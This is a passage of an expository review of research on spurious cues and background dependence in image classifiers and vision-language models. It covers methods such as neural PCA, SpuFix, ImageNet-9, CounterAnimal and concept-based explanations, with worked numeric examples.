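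Singla and Feizi's amplified images start from photographs that already contain the cue, and often the object too. An image generated from a grey starting point can show whether the network needs the object. The procedure increases only one component, not the network's confidence in the class. If the network still labels the result "hummingbird" with high confidence, the feeder is probably enough to produce that label.

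For every ImageNet class, the researchers generated images for the 128 components that varied most and kept the ten with the highest confidence. A machine-learning researcher then examined each image alongside five training photographs and their heatmaps. A component counted as spurious only if the generated image mainly showed something outside the object, all five photographs contained it, and the heatmaps focused on it. Reviewing all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious components remained across 233 classes.

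The spurious features found with neural PCA include the feeder for "hummingbird", which is visible in 15% of that class's training images, and graffiti for "freight car". The extended Salient ImageNet has more spurious features but lists none for either class. When the researchers applied neural PCA to Singla and Feizi's own network, the feeder appeared among the first five components, so the choice of network does not explain why Salient ImageNet omits it.

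### Photographs of the cue without the object

Images generated from a grey starting image are artificial, so the researchers also searched a collection of nine million images for real photographs that contain the cue but not the object, looking at those with the highest values of *α_l*. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. For the freight car class, for example, the photographs show graffiti but no freight car. Two people confirmed that each photograph contained the cue without the object, and at least two of four classifiers had labelled it with the class.

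A classifier's score on this dataset is the mean AUC over the 100 classes. For "hummingbird", the AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher "hummingbird" probability to a random test photograph of a hummingbird than to a random photograph of the cue alone. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The right-hand column shows the effect of SpuFix, a correction described below.

| Network | Training images | Mean AUC | With SpuFix |
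|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| EVA-G | Other large collections, then ImageNet | 0.919 | 0.925 |

Training first on the larger version of ImageNet helped both networks that can be compared in the table. One likely reason is that this version has separate classes for some of the cues, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. A network that has learned to classify bird feeders separately should be less likely to treat a feeder as part of a hummingbird.

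The researchers selected photographs that had already misled at least two classifiers, so the scores measure how networks handle known problem cases, not how often such cases occur. The AUC also depends only on how the probabilities rank the images, so a classifier that labelled every feeder "hummingbird" with 80% confidence and every real hummingbird with 99% would score a perfect 1.

These scores are for networks from 2023 or earlier, and later studies used other measures. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) reports images in which one ImageNet object is clearly visible, but adding an object from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes the classifier choose a different class that is not in the picture. Cues of this kind also strongly affected ViT-L/16, a larger version of ViT-B.

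*SpurLens* (2025) examined the same 100 classes with models that process both images and text. GPT-4 proposed 32 possible cues for each class, and the researchers compared how well a model recognised the object with and without each cue. For GPT-4o-mini, the largest gap for "American alligator" was 17.3 percentage points, with water as the cue, and the largest for "indigo bunting" was 4.7 points, with a branch as the cue. Picking the largest of many gaps, each measured on a small set of photographs, tends to exaggerate the effect. Even so, the larger gaps suggest that background cues also affect models beyond classifiers trained only on ImageNet.

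### Removing a component from the score

Because neural PCA writes the logit as a sum, it also offers a simple way to weaken a cue. SpuFix subtracts the contributions of the spurious components whenever they are positive:

*z_c*(corrected) = *z_c* − [max(*α_l*, 0), added up over the spurious components *l* of class *c*]

If the feeder component raises the "hummingbird" logit by 3 above the class average, the correction subtracts those 3, but it makes no change when the component lowers the logit. For a different network, SpuFix finds the direction in that network's own logit terms that varies most closely with *α_l* across the training images of the class, then removes positive contributions along that direction. This requires no retraining or new labels.

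The correction raised the mean AUC of every ImageNet classifier in the table. The gain was large for the robust ResNet-50, from which the components came, and mostly small for the others. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed in the larger networks, but fell from 57.4% to 56.8% in the robust network. The researchers regard this drop as rather positive. Some of the new errors are on photographs from classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", where cropping has often removed the object, leaving only the surroundings to suggest the label.

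Those errors are an improvement if the classifier should report only visible pucks, but if it should guess what a hockey photograph is about, it has lost useful context. SpuFix also stops eucalyptus leaves from counting as evidence for a koala when a real one is half hidden behind them. Overall accuracy changed little, but accuracy on such images could still have fallen more.

### When only the probabilities are available

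All of these methods need access to the inside of a network, but companies often offer classifiers as online services that return nothing except probabilities. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, search for cues in this situation by trying out descriptions in words. The search repeats four steps:

1. An image generator draws a picture from a short description, at first "a picture of a random object".
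2. The classifier returns the probability *s_t* of the chosen class.
3. A program compares this probability with a moving average of the earlier ones. It turns the result into a written instruction, for example to continue in the same direction with small adjustments.
4. One language model uses the instruction to suggest changes, and another rewrites the description.

The search ends when the classifier has assigned ten pictures in a row to the class, or after 1,000 rounds. Each round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so a full search for one class takes around four hours. The system also takes single words from the successful descriptions, generates a picture for each and has the classifier score it. The five highest-scoring words become the explanation.

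For a version of ViT-B, this procedure showed that generic scenes of typing activate the class "space bar", whether or not the key is visible. Carnemolla and colleagues argue that "typing at a keyboard" therefore accurately describes what the classifier has learned, even though it is a poor definition of a space bar. For ResNet-50, water, waves or sea animals often activated the class "snorkel" when no snorkel was visible. The "space bar" result is more convincing because Singla and Feizi's workers, who examined a different network by a different method, had also placed all five of the class's leading features outside the key.

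A description is still a less precise test than a photograph, because the image generator may add things that were associated in its training with what is described. For example, it may add hands, a desk and a monitor to a picture of someone typing, even if the description does not mention them. A high probability then shows that something in the scene activates the class, but not that the description identifies the right part.

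Carnemolla and colleagues checked the method on 30 ImageNet classes by measuring how similar in meaning its words were to the class name. The similarity was 0.64 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for ViT-B, compared with 0.03 for random words. CLIP-Dissect, a method that needs the network's weights and a set of images, reached 0.77 and 0.27 for the same networks. When the similarity is low, the classifier may depend on the surroundings, as with "space bar", or the search may have failed. Carnemolla and colleagues describe such a failure for "howler monkey", where the classifier seems to use textures that are hard to put into words.

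A test on Waterbirds avoids this ambiguity because the misleading cue is known. The search began with "a picture of a bird", and another model described the successful pictures in detail. The most frequent words in these descriptions included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. Carnemolla and colleagues used these words to sort the training photographs into groups and retrained the classifier with Sagawa and colleagues' method. Its accuracy on the worst group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the true groups were available. Unlike the search, the retraining required the training photographs.

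### The same importance for snow and for fingers

Each of these methods can show that a network uses a non-target concept, but importance scores don't distinguish a concept like snow from one like fingers. If a "snow" feature for "wolf" and a "fingers" feature for "Band-Aid" each have a weight of 0.5 and an average strength of 2, both have an importance of 1 in Singla and Feizi's formula. A TCAV score or a Sobol index could also be equally high for both.

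The label "spurious" in the published results therefore comes from a rule the researchers added. Singla and Feizi's rule counts a matchstick's flame as spurious. Under the stricter rule in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, the flame would count only if the network predicted "matchstick" for an image of a flame without a match. So the totals of 630 and 322 measure different quantities.

Even the stricter rule does not show whether a cue is necessary when the object is clearly visible, or whether the cue's association with the object is stable across environments.

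## How much classifiers depend on the background

Researchers can measure how much a classifier depends on the background as a whole by altering photographs and comparing its predictions. They can show the object alone, show the background alone, or move the object onto another background. Because this requires no access to the network's features, they can run the same tests on dozens of classifiers.

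### Three ways to alter a photograph

Replacing the background of a photograph with plain black or grey and measuring the drop in accuracy gives an estimate of how much the classifier relied on the background. But classifiers are rarely trained on such images, so the unfamiliar background may cause part of the drop. An inaccurate outline can also remove part of the object, such as an animal's paw, or leave some of the original background, such as grass, around it.

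Testing a classifier on the background alone shows whether the surroundings carry enough information to produce the right label, but not whether the classifier uses that information when the object is visible. The main difficulty is removing the object without leaving clues about it. Filling its exact outline with black keeps its shape visible, and even a black rectangle shows its size. Inpainting programs, which fill the gap with invented scenery, hide the outline but may add objects that usually belong there. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, avoided them because such a program might learn to fill a gap on a flower with an insect.

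The most direct way to test whether the background can change a classifier's answer while the object is in view is to move the object onto another background. However, the composite may have rough edges, inconsistent lighting or an object of an impossible size, which can also cause errors. Researchers can control for this by also pasting the object onto a background that suits its class. Both composites then contain similar traces of editing, so a difference between the classifier's answers is better evidence of the background's effect.

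### The background gap in ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, to make a dataset called ImageNet-9. Networks they trained only on backgrounds reached about 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. To see how much the size of the hole left by removing the object had helped, they tested a network trained only on objects against black. It labelled about 23% of the backgrounds correctly, so size explains some of the result but probably not most of it.

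Their main measure, the background gap, is accuracy on composites with a background from the object's own class minus accuracy on composites with a background from a random class. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 in per cent.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
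| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background gap | 6.0 | 14.3 |

The network trained on ImageNet loses 19.9 points of accuracy on random backgrounds. It loses 13.9 points even in the control, where the new background comes from the right class, so the random backgrounds don't account for the whole 19.9-point loss. Much of the loss in the control probably comes from cutting and pasting. Across all the networks tested, the gap between the two losses was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why the gap was larger with nine classes. Training with finer classes reduced it only slightly, and adding more photographs had almost no effect.

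The paper also reports that for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's class instead. This is a worst case, because the researchers searched many backgrounds for one that worked. The paper further reports that the classifier needed the background for about 35% of the test images, meaning that it labelled the original correctly but failed when the object was pasted onto a random background. That figure is probably too high, because it has no control for the effects of pasting.

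Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they also tended to have smaller background gaps. So a network can learn more from backgrounds and still be less likely to be misled by a wrong background.

### Grading the mismatch

ImageNet-9 separates matching backgrounds from random ones but does not grade how badly an object and a background fit together. *How Far Is Too Far?* grades this mismatch using a dataset called ImageNet-OOC1k. The researchers cut out 12,321 objects from 918 ImageNet classes and prepared 1,137 backgrounds by removing the original object with an inpainting program and checking each result by eye. They then pasted objects onto 260 of these backgrounds and tested 35 models on the resulting 953,862 composites.

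They calculated the distance between classes from the weights that classifiers use to compute their logits. If *w_i* is the list of weights for class *i*, its distance from class *j* is

*D_ij* = 1 − (*w_i* · *w_j*) / (|*w_i*| |*w_j*|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction. Suppose there are only two features, with weights of (3, 4) for one bird, (4, 3) for another and (4, −3) for a television. The distance from the first bird is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04 to the second and 1 − 0 = 1 to the television. The researchers calculated these distances for ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them. For a background from a photograph of a jacamar, a tropical bird, they ranked the objects to paste onto it by how far their classes were from "jacamar".

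The dataset also includes backgrounds on their own. The models identified the missing object's class in 13.3% of these, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. About 25% of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes closest to the correct one, compared with about 3% expected by chance, so a background can narrow down the possible labels without determining which is right.

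In the composites, accuracy fell with distance in all 35 models. It dropped by 9 to 19 points from the closest 25 classes to the most distant 25, with an average drop of 14.5. Part of this drop had other causes, and the average shrank to 9.9 points when the researchers adjusted for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of each background and cut-out. Adjusting for cut-outs made the most difference, because some are harder to recognise on any background. In a separate sample, adjusting for visible edges hardly changed the result.

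The measure of distance may make some decline almost inevitable. If two bird classes have similar classifier weights, a background feature that raises one's logit will usually raise the other's too, but it will help less when the object is a television. The researchers addressed part of this objection by recalculating the distances from three networks pretrained without labels, after adding a classification layer to each. Accuracy still fell by 12.0 points, so the result does not depend on the original ten classifiers.

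But when the researchers used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, as the measure, accuracy fell at first and then rose again. The finding therefore concerns how classifiers separate classes. It does not show that objects become harder to recognise as their surroundings look stranger to people.

### Backgrounds that reverse the trend

The decline is an average over 260 backgrounds, and on 76 of them accuracy tended to rise with distance. These 76 were more often human-related scenes, such as rooms and roads, while the backgrounds with the strongest decline were mostly nature scenes. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a particular room or road will affect recognition. The researchers hypothesize that nature scenes may create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, whereas many kinds of object are plausible in a room, but they did not measure which pairings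 are plausible.

### Objects found and then lost

The study also examined how some of the errors arise inside vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them in each layer. ViT-B/16, a version of ViT-B with 196 patches, also has a class token, a list of numbers that collects information from all the patches. The network computes its answer from this token.

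The researchers also applied the final classification step to each patch to get a prediction for each one. They called an error "found but lost" if at least 20 patches were classified correctly as the object but the network's overall prediction was wrong. In a sample of 75,000 composites, ViT-B/16 classified 57.2% correctly, and 14.1% were found but lost, about a third of all errors. The correct class was among the network's top five predictions in 98.7% of these cases, typically in second place.

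To see whether they could reverse such errors, the researchers swapped the top two answers when the scores were close, the classes were dissimilar, and the patches supporting the second answer lay closer together. This rule corrected 4,705 errors and introduced 456 new ones, raising accuracy by 5.7 points. The gain is probably overstated because the researchers chose the rule's thresholds on the same images. On four other vision transformers, the rule raised accuracy by only 0.9 to 1.9 points.

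These results suggest that the network sometimes has enough information to recognise the object but gives too much weight to the background in its final answer. However, the class predicted from a patch does not show what is in that patch, because information about the object has spread to other patches by that stage. In the clearest correct cases, an average of 142 of the 196 patches gave the object's class, although the objects covered only about a tenth of the image. Found-but-lost cases also explain little of the decline with distance, because few patches gave the right class in most of the additional errors.

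### CounterAnimal and vision-language models

CLIP and similar vision-language models learn from very large collections of captioned images and label a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a zebra". They do well on many robustness tests, but in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of those tests target the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet. Their own test, CounterAnimal, targets CLIP and uses real photographs, which avoids the problems of cut-and-pasted images.

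Wang and colleagues downloaded animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the classes for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each class, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. The final dataset has 13,100 photographs from 45 classes. For polar bears, accuracy was 97.6% on snow and 70.9% on grass.

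The model used to choose the groups was right on 67.1% of the easy photographs and 37.0% of the hard ones. The selection exaggerates this gap because it favoured backgrounds on which that model happened to do badly. The gap was 9 to 24 points for the other CLIP models and 8 to 20 points for models trained on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ImageNet models are more robust to these cues.

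That comparison favors ImageNet models, because the dataset could not include backgrounds that misled only them. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, on a test that included 50 cues already known from ImageNet. Which kind of model seems more robust may depend on which models' errors researchers used to build the test.

A more basic weakness of CounterAnimal is that its two groups contain different animals. A bear on grass may also be farther away, partly turned or covered in mud. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by cutting out the animals and placing them on a grey background. For one CLIP model, the gap between the groups shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The backgrounds therefore matter, but the hard photographs seem to be harder for other reasons too.

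The split between the two causes is only approximate, because Rubinstein and colleagues used the true label to help choose each outline and enlarged the animals by cropping. With AlphaCLIP, a model that takes the outline as an extra input, the gap shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence that the background hardly matters, since AlphaCLIP still receives the whole photograph.

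### Masking clusters of patches

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, attribute even less of the difficulty to backgrounds. Their method, cluster-based concept importance, measures which regions of an image support CLIP's answer:

1. CLIP represents each patch as a list of numbers. A clustering program sorts patches with similar numbers into seven groups, which might correspond to a bird, the water and the sky.
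2. CLIP compares the whole image with the text for a class, giving a similarity *s*.
3. The method blocks one cluster at a time, so that the class token cannot collect information from its patches. The similarity with cluster *k* blocked is *s_k*.
4. The importance of the cluster is its share of the total drop in similarity:

*w_k* = (*s* − *s_k*) / [(*s* − *s_1*) + … + (*s* − *s_7*)]

Suppose the similarity is 0.30. Blocking the bird lowers it to 0.24, blocking the water to 0.27 and blocking the sky to 0.29, while blocking the other clusters has no effect. The drops are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, so the bird has an importance of 60%, the water 30% and the sky 10%.

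This avoids painting over pixels, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of fill, as it does with LIME. But patches exchange information in every layer, so the patches that show the bird may also carry information about the water. The paper describes blocking the cluster in every layer, whereas the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* says the method does so only in the final block of layers. If the supplement is right, information about the water can still reach the class token through the bird's patches, and the method will understate the importance of the background.

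Agarwal and colleagues classify CLIP's errors by making a heatmap for each wrong answer and comparing it with an outline of the foreground drawn by another program. If the heatmap mainly overlaps the background, they count the error as background-driven. For the remaining errors, GPT-4o judges whether the true and predicted classes look alike, as a chimpanzee and a siamang (a large gibbon) do. Because the outlining program is instructed to include all foreground objects, an error caused by a bucket beside an animal would not count as background-driven, even though the bucket is not part of the target object.

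### What the percentages measure

Agarwal and colleagues applied this method to CounterAnimal and to their own dataset, COVAR. For COVAR, they took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to place every object in 20 settings, from a savanna to a living room. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Another set of images shows the same objects at smaller sizes within larger scenes.

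The paper's figures for background-driven errors are shares of the wrong answers, not of all images. On COVAR's new backgrounds, CLIP was wrong 47.8% of the time, but the figures for background-driven errors (15.6%) and confusions between similar classes (43.7%) add up to 59.3%, which is too high for shares of all images. The last column of the table converts the background figures to shares of all images.

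| Test images | Wrong answers (% of images) | Background-driven (% of wrong answers) | Background-driven (% of images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterAnimal, easy | 32.1 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| CounterAnimal, hard | 46.6 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| COVAR, new backgrounds | 47.8 | 15.6 | 7.5 |
| COVAR, smaller objects | 75.0 | 33.9 | 25.4 |

Agarwal and colleagues argue that background-driven errors make up similar shares of the errors on easy and hard photographs, 6.2% and 7.3%, and that this undermines the idea that backgrounds explain the gap between the two groups. Measured as a share of all photographs, these errors rise from 2.0% to 3.4%, which weakens the argument slightly but accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Confusions between similar classes make up 60.4% of the errors on CounterAnimal.

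### How both results can hold

On COVAR, changing the background lowered accuracy by 23.8 percentage points, but the method attributes errors to the background in only 7.5% of the images. Both figures can be right because losing a familiar background can lead to an error even when the new background does not cause it.

Suppose a polar bear's body gives "polar bear" a score of 5.0 and "brown bear" a score of 5.5, and snow adds 2.0 to "polar bear". The classifier correctly predicts "polar bear" on snow, by 7.0 to 5.5, but predicts "brown bear" on grass that affects neither score, by 5.5 to 5.0. A heatmap for "brown bear" would highlight only the animal, so Agarwal and colleagues would count the error as a confusion between similar species, even though it happened because the snow the classifier relied on was gone.

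The method therefore finds backgrounds that support a wrong answer but misses errors caused by the loss of helpful context, whereas moving the object captures both kinds of error. This limits what the method can show about CounterAnimal, where some confusions between similar species may occur because the usual background is missing. Rubinstein and colleagues' test allows for this possibility, which may be one reason they found a larger role for the background.

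The fall of 23.8 points may overestimate the background's effect, because an image editor can alter the object while changing its surroundings. COVAR has no control like the one in ImageNet-9, which places each object on a new background that suits its class. In a check, 41 people rated how well the edited images preserved the object, giving an average score of 4.86 out of 5. This suggests that the editing preserved the object's general appearance, but people could easily overlook a small change in the markings that distinguish one lizard from another.

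Dependence on the background also varies with object size. In COVAR's images of smaller objects, background-driven errors rise to about a quarter of all images. For example, CLIP correctly classifies an African elephant on a railway track, but labels the image "freight car" when the elephant is smaller. Part of the increase may come from the method, since a heatmap is more likely to fall on the background when the background fills most of the image. But the increase also fits the evidence that people rely more on context when an object is small.

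## Tests that separate a spurious cue from supporting context

Two equally important cues can affect a prediction in different ways, as two imaginary classifiers that add up points show. The first predicts "wolf" if the total is at least 2.5. A wolf adds 2 points and snow adds 3. The second predicts "mouse" if the total is at least 3.5. A computer mouse adds 4 points in full view and 1 when half hidden, and a desk adds 3.

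| Photograph | Points | Threshold | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2.5 | "Wolf" |
| Wolf on grass | 2 | 2.5 | Not "wolf" |
| Snow alone | 3 | 2.5 | "Wolf" |
| Mouse on a desk | 4 + 3 = 7 | 3.5 | "Mouse" |
| Mouse alone | 4 | 3.5 | "Mouse" |
| Desk alone | 3 | 3.5 | Not "mouse" |
| Half-hidden mouse on a desk | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3.5 | "Mouse" |
| Half-hidden mouse alone | 1 | 3.5 | Not "mouse" |

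Snow and the desk each add 3 points, but snow alone is sufficient for the answer "wolf", while the desk alone is not sufficient for "mouse". Snow is also necessary, because the wolf without snow does not score high enough for the answer "wolf". The desk is necessary only when the mouse is half hidden, and then the visible part of the mouse is necessary too.

Removing a cue would not show whether it is spurious or supporting context. Taking the snow away from the wolf changes the classifier's answer, and so does taking the desk away from the half-hidden mouse. Photographs also vary in how much they depend on context. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024) shows a dog that is nearly impossible to identify without its owners in the picture, a second photograph in which recognition is difficult without the background, and a third in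 which the background gives no useful information.

In a real network, the threshold is the highest logit among the other classes, so it changes from image to image. Other objects can also add to the score if they resemble the class. The desk alone misses the threshold by half a point, but a bar of soap that looks slightly like a mouse and adds 0.6 points would bring the total to 3.6, which is above the threshold. A good test of sufficiency therefore shows the cue both by itself and beside other objects. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduced the artificial dog images mentioned earlier, tests for harmful cues in this way. Its test images show a dog of another breed, so the background has to outweigh the evidence for that breed to change the prediction.

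Average results suggest that most ImageNet backgrounds are supporting context, like the desk, rather than spurious cues, like the snow. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, classifiers seldom predicted the right label from the surroundings alone, and removing the surroundings lowered accuracy by about the same amount whichever of three neutral backgrounds replaced them. But an average can hide a few spurious cues, so researchers also need to test individual concepts.

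### Minimal sets of concepts

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for sets of concepts that are sufficient or necessary for a prediction. Their method produces two kinds of explanation:

- An abductive explanation is a smallest possible set of concepts that preserves the prediction when the network keeps them, whichever of the other concepts it loses.
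- A contrastive explanation is a smallest possible set of concepts whose removal changes the prediction while everything else stays.

"Smallest possible" means that no concept can be left out of the set. An image can have several explanations of each kind.

For the wolf in snow, {snow} is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive one, so the wolf appears in neither. For the mouse in full view, {mouse} is the only explanation of either kind. For the half-hidden mouse, the abductive explanation is {mouse, desk}, and there are two contrastive explanations, {mouse} and {desk}. These sets distinguish the three cases, whereas snow and the desk both scored 3 points.

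To apply the idea to real networks, Canizales and colleagues take concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder and learn a mapping between CLIP's internal representation and that of the network under study. A concept's strength in an image is the cosine similarity between the concept's vector and the image's representation. A negative value means that the image is unlike the concept.

The experiments tested CLIP, ResNet-18 and VGG19 with vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. "Harbour" alone was sufficient for the correct answer on some photographs of ships, as was "forest" on some photographs of deer. One contrastive explanation for "ship" combined "bay" with a negative strength for "countryside". Erasing this negative strength sets it to zero, which makes the image slightly more like countryside.

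An image can have hundreds or thousands of such explanations, but most of them apply to few other images. In most of the cases Canizales and colleagues studied, ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image. Explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than longer ones.

These sets show how the network uses concepts, but not which concepts it should use. The researchers therefore used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge whether each concept was relevant to the class. They considered an explanation fully plausible if the concepts with positive strengths were relevant and those with negative strengths were not. The networks relied more on plausible explanations than on implausible ones, but a significant share of explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. Canizales and colleagues cite water in images of ships as an example of a spurious concept, because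 it is highly correlated with ships but not causal.

### What remains after a concept is erased

Canizales and colleagues found "harbour" sufficient only within the network's representation, and did not show the network a harbour without a ship. One of their erasure methods sets the strength of the erased concepts to zero, keeps the strength of the others, and otherwise changes the representation as little as possible. Anything the vocabulary does not describe, possibly including parts of the ship, therefore stays in the representation.

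Keeping one concept while erasing a similar one can also produce a representation unlike that of any photograph. Suppose the vector for "harbour" is (1, 0), the vector for "ship" is (0.6, 0.8), and the image's representation is (1, 1). To keep the harbour's strength at 1 and reduce the ship's to 0, the method has to move the representation to (1, −0.75). This changes the sign of the second number, even though the edit was meant only to remove the ship. The network's output at such a point may differ from its output for a real harbour.

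Some of the explanations are another reason for caution. One of the five most widely shared explanations for "ship" in CLIP combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea", and a common one for satellite images of annual crops was "fairy". CLIP may use a visual pattern that happens to lie close to the vector for "sausage", but the word does not describe that pattern. Canizales and colleagues suggest that VGG19's explanations may have low plausibility because its representation was converted poorly to CLIP's, not because of the network's own reasoning.

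To make the search practical, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the original answer. A program can then confirm that "harbour" is sufficient with a single calculation, in which all the other concepts are erased. Without this assumption, in a vocabulary of 300 concepts, it would have to try every combination of the other 299, or about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

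Their experiments support this assumption, but it could fail when the background is misleading. Suppose an apple adds 4 points to "apple", an apple tree adds 2 points to "apple", and a tennis court adds 5 to "tennis ball". With all three in the picture, the classifier answers "apple", by 6 to 5. The shortcut would count the apple alone as sufficient, because without the tree and court "apple" wins by 4 to 0. But with the court restored and the tree still missing, "tennis ball" wins by 5 to 4, so the correct explanation is {apple, tree}.

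Concept vectors learned from examples can also capture features that merely accompany the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) examines when a classifier trained to detect one concept will also use such features, and implies that erasing what the classifier detects can erase something else as well. *Probing the Probes* found that concept vectors often separate images accurately while relying heavily on these accompanying features. Erasing "snow" could then also erase part of the wolf, and snow would seem necessary for the prediction even if the image classifier relied on the wolf.

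### The limits of removal

Joshi and colleagues point out that changing a cue and checking the answer tests only whether the cue is necessary. A necessary cue isn't always spurious, since a good text classifier should change its answer when "not" is removed from a sentence. Testing whether a cue is sufficient requires keeping it and changing the rest of the example, which can introduce new difficulties.

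They demonstrated this with RoBERTa-large, a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They used pairs that share most of their words but where the second sentence does not follow from the first, so a model that relied only on shared words would fail. It was right on 93.6% of such pairs from the collection used for training and testing, but on only 56.2% of pairs from a specially built test with unfamiliar grammar. Part of the lower score therefore reflects the grammar. Photographs of feeders without hummingbirds could mislead researchers in the same way if the lighting or viewpoint also differs from that in the training photographs.

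Joshi and colleagues also trained the model on examples in which the cues no longer predicted the label, then removed information about each cue from the model's representation. Accuracy fell considerably when they removed information about shared words, but changed little when they removed information about exclamation marks, which they had inserted as a misleading cue.

This procedure does not carry over directly to a desk. Shared words help determine the relation between two sentences even when they do not predict the label by themselves, whereas a desk only makes a mouse more likely. If the test images show desks equally often with mice and with soap, removing the desk does not reduce accuracy, and the desk would appear irrelevant. Testing whether the desk is useful requires test images with the same association between desks and mice as the images people will submit.

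### Weight compared with co-occurrence

Another rule compares how much a network relies on a concept with how often the concept accompanies the object. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, apply it to vision transformers. Each layer of these networks exchanges information between image patches, then processes each patch separately. The researchers train an additional network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the per-patch step from a dictionary of 6,144 features, only about 35 of which are active at a time. A person names each feature by looking at the images that activate it most.

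Features in earlier layers influence those in later ones, and the transcoder's weights show how strongly. For an earlier feature *s* and a later feature *t*, the weight is

*w_st* = (what *s* adds in the layers between them) · (the pattern *t* responds to)

Chen and colleagues call the resulting network of concepts a concept circuit. To look for spurious cues, they choose the feature with the most influence on a class's logit and examine the earlier features connected to it. They then measure how often these features are active together with it in images of the class:

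- If the weight is high and the two rarely occur together, the concept is spurious.
- If the weight is high and they often occur together, the concept is causal.
- If the weight is low and they often occur together, the concept does not help to distinguish the class.

In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the rule identified graffiti as a spurious cue for "freight car" and bird feeders as one for "hummingbird". *Spurious Features Everywhere* had already found both cues by other means, which supports the rule, but two examples are too few to estimate how often it is wrong.

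The rule takes a high weight between two features that rarely occur together as the sign of a spurious cue, but this combination is also the most likely to be an accident. A person would therefore have to test each candidate on images before accepting it. Chen and colleagues warn that such accidental weights can arise because all features share the same limited list of numbers. In their concept circuits, they correct for this by multiplying each weight by how often the two features are active together. Disabling the ten concepts with the highest weights for each of 50 classes lowered the ViT's accuracy from 70% to 44% with the multiplied weights, but only to 60% with the original ones. Disabling random concepts lowered it to 66%.

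The same study reports a more substantial result on Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird. Chen and colleagues identified the features CLIP used for training images with water backgrounds and those it used for training images with land backgrounds. They treated features common to both as signs of the bird and the rest as background. Replacing the background features with their average values raised accuracy on waterbirds on land, the worst group, from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. The choice of features mattered, since removing randomly chosen features instead lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 22%.

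This is good evidence that the method can locate background features inside a network. It does not test the rule about co-occurrence, because the researchers already knew which cue was misleading and sorted the training images by background. They also report no figures for birds on water, where removing the features could have done harm. They acknowledge that the method captures the exchange of information between patches only indirectly, and that its circuits do not fully describe causal relations.

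### Stability across environments

Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, apply the stability definition by looking for cues whose influence changes from one group of photographs to another. Their method, DISC, does not require anyone to say where the photographs came from:

1. An image generator produces 200 pictures for each of 224 concepts, such as "bed". The method learns a concept vector from these pictures, as TCAV does.
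2. A network trained in the ordinary way processes the training photographs. A clustering program divides each class into groups of photographs that the network represents similarly.
3. The method combines one group from each class to form an environment, so that every environment contains all the classes.
4. For each environment, the method calculates how further training on that environment alone would change the network's final weights. Comparing this change with a concept vector gives a score for how strongly the environment favours using the concept for a class.
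5. The variance of these scores across environments is the concept's sensitivity. A high value counts as evidence that the concept is spurious.

Suppose "bed" scores 0.9 for "cat" among indoor photographs and 0.1 among outdoor ones, while a cat's shape scores 0.6 and 0.5. The variance is 0.16 for the bed and 0.0025 for the shape, so the method would flag the bed.

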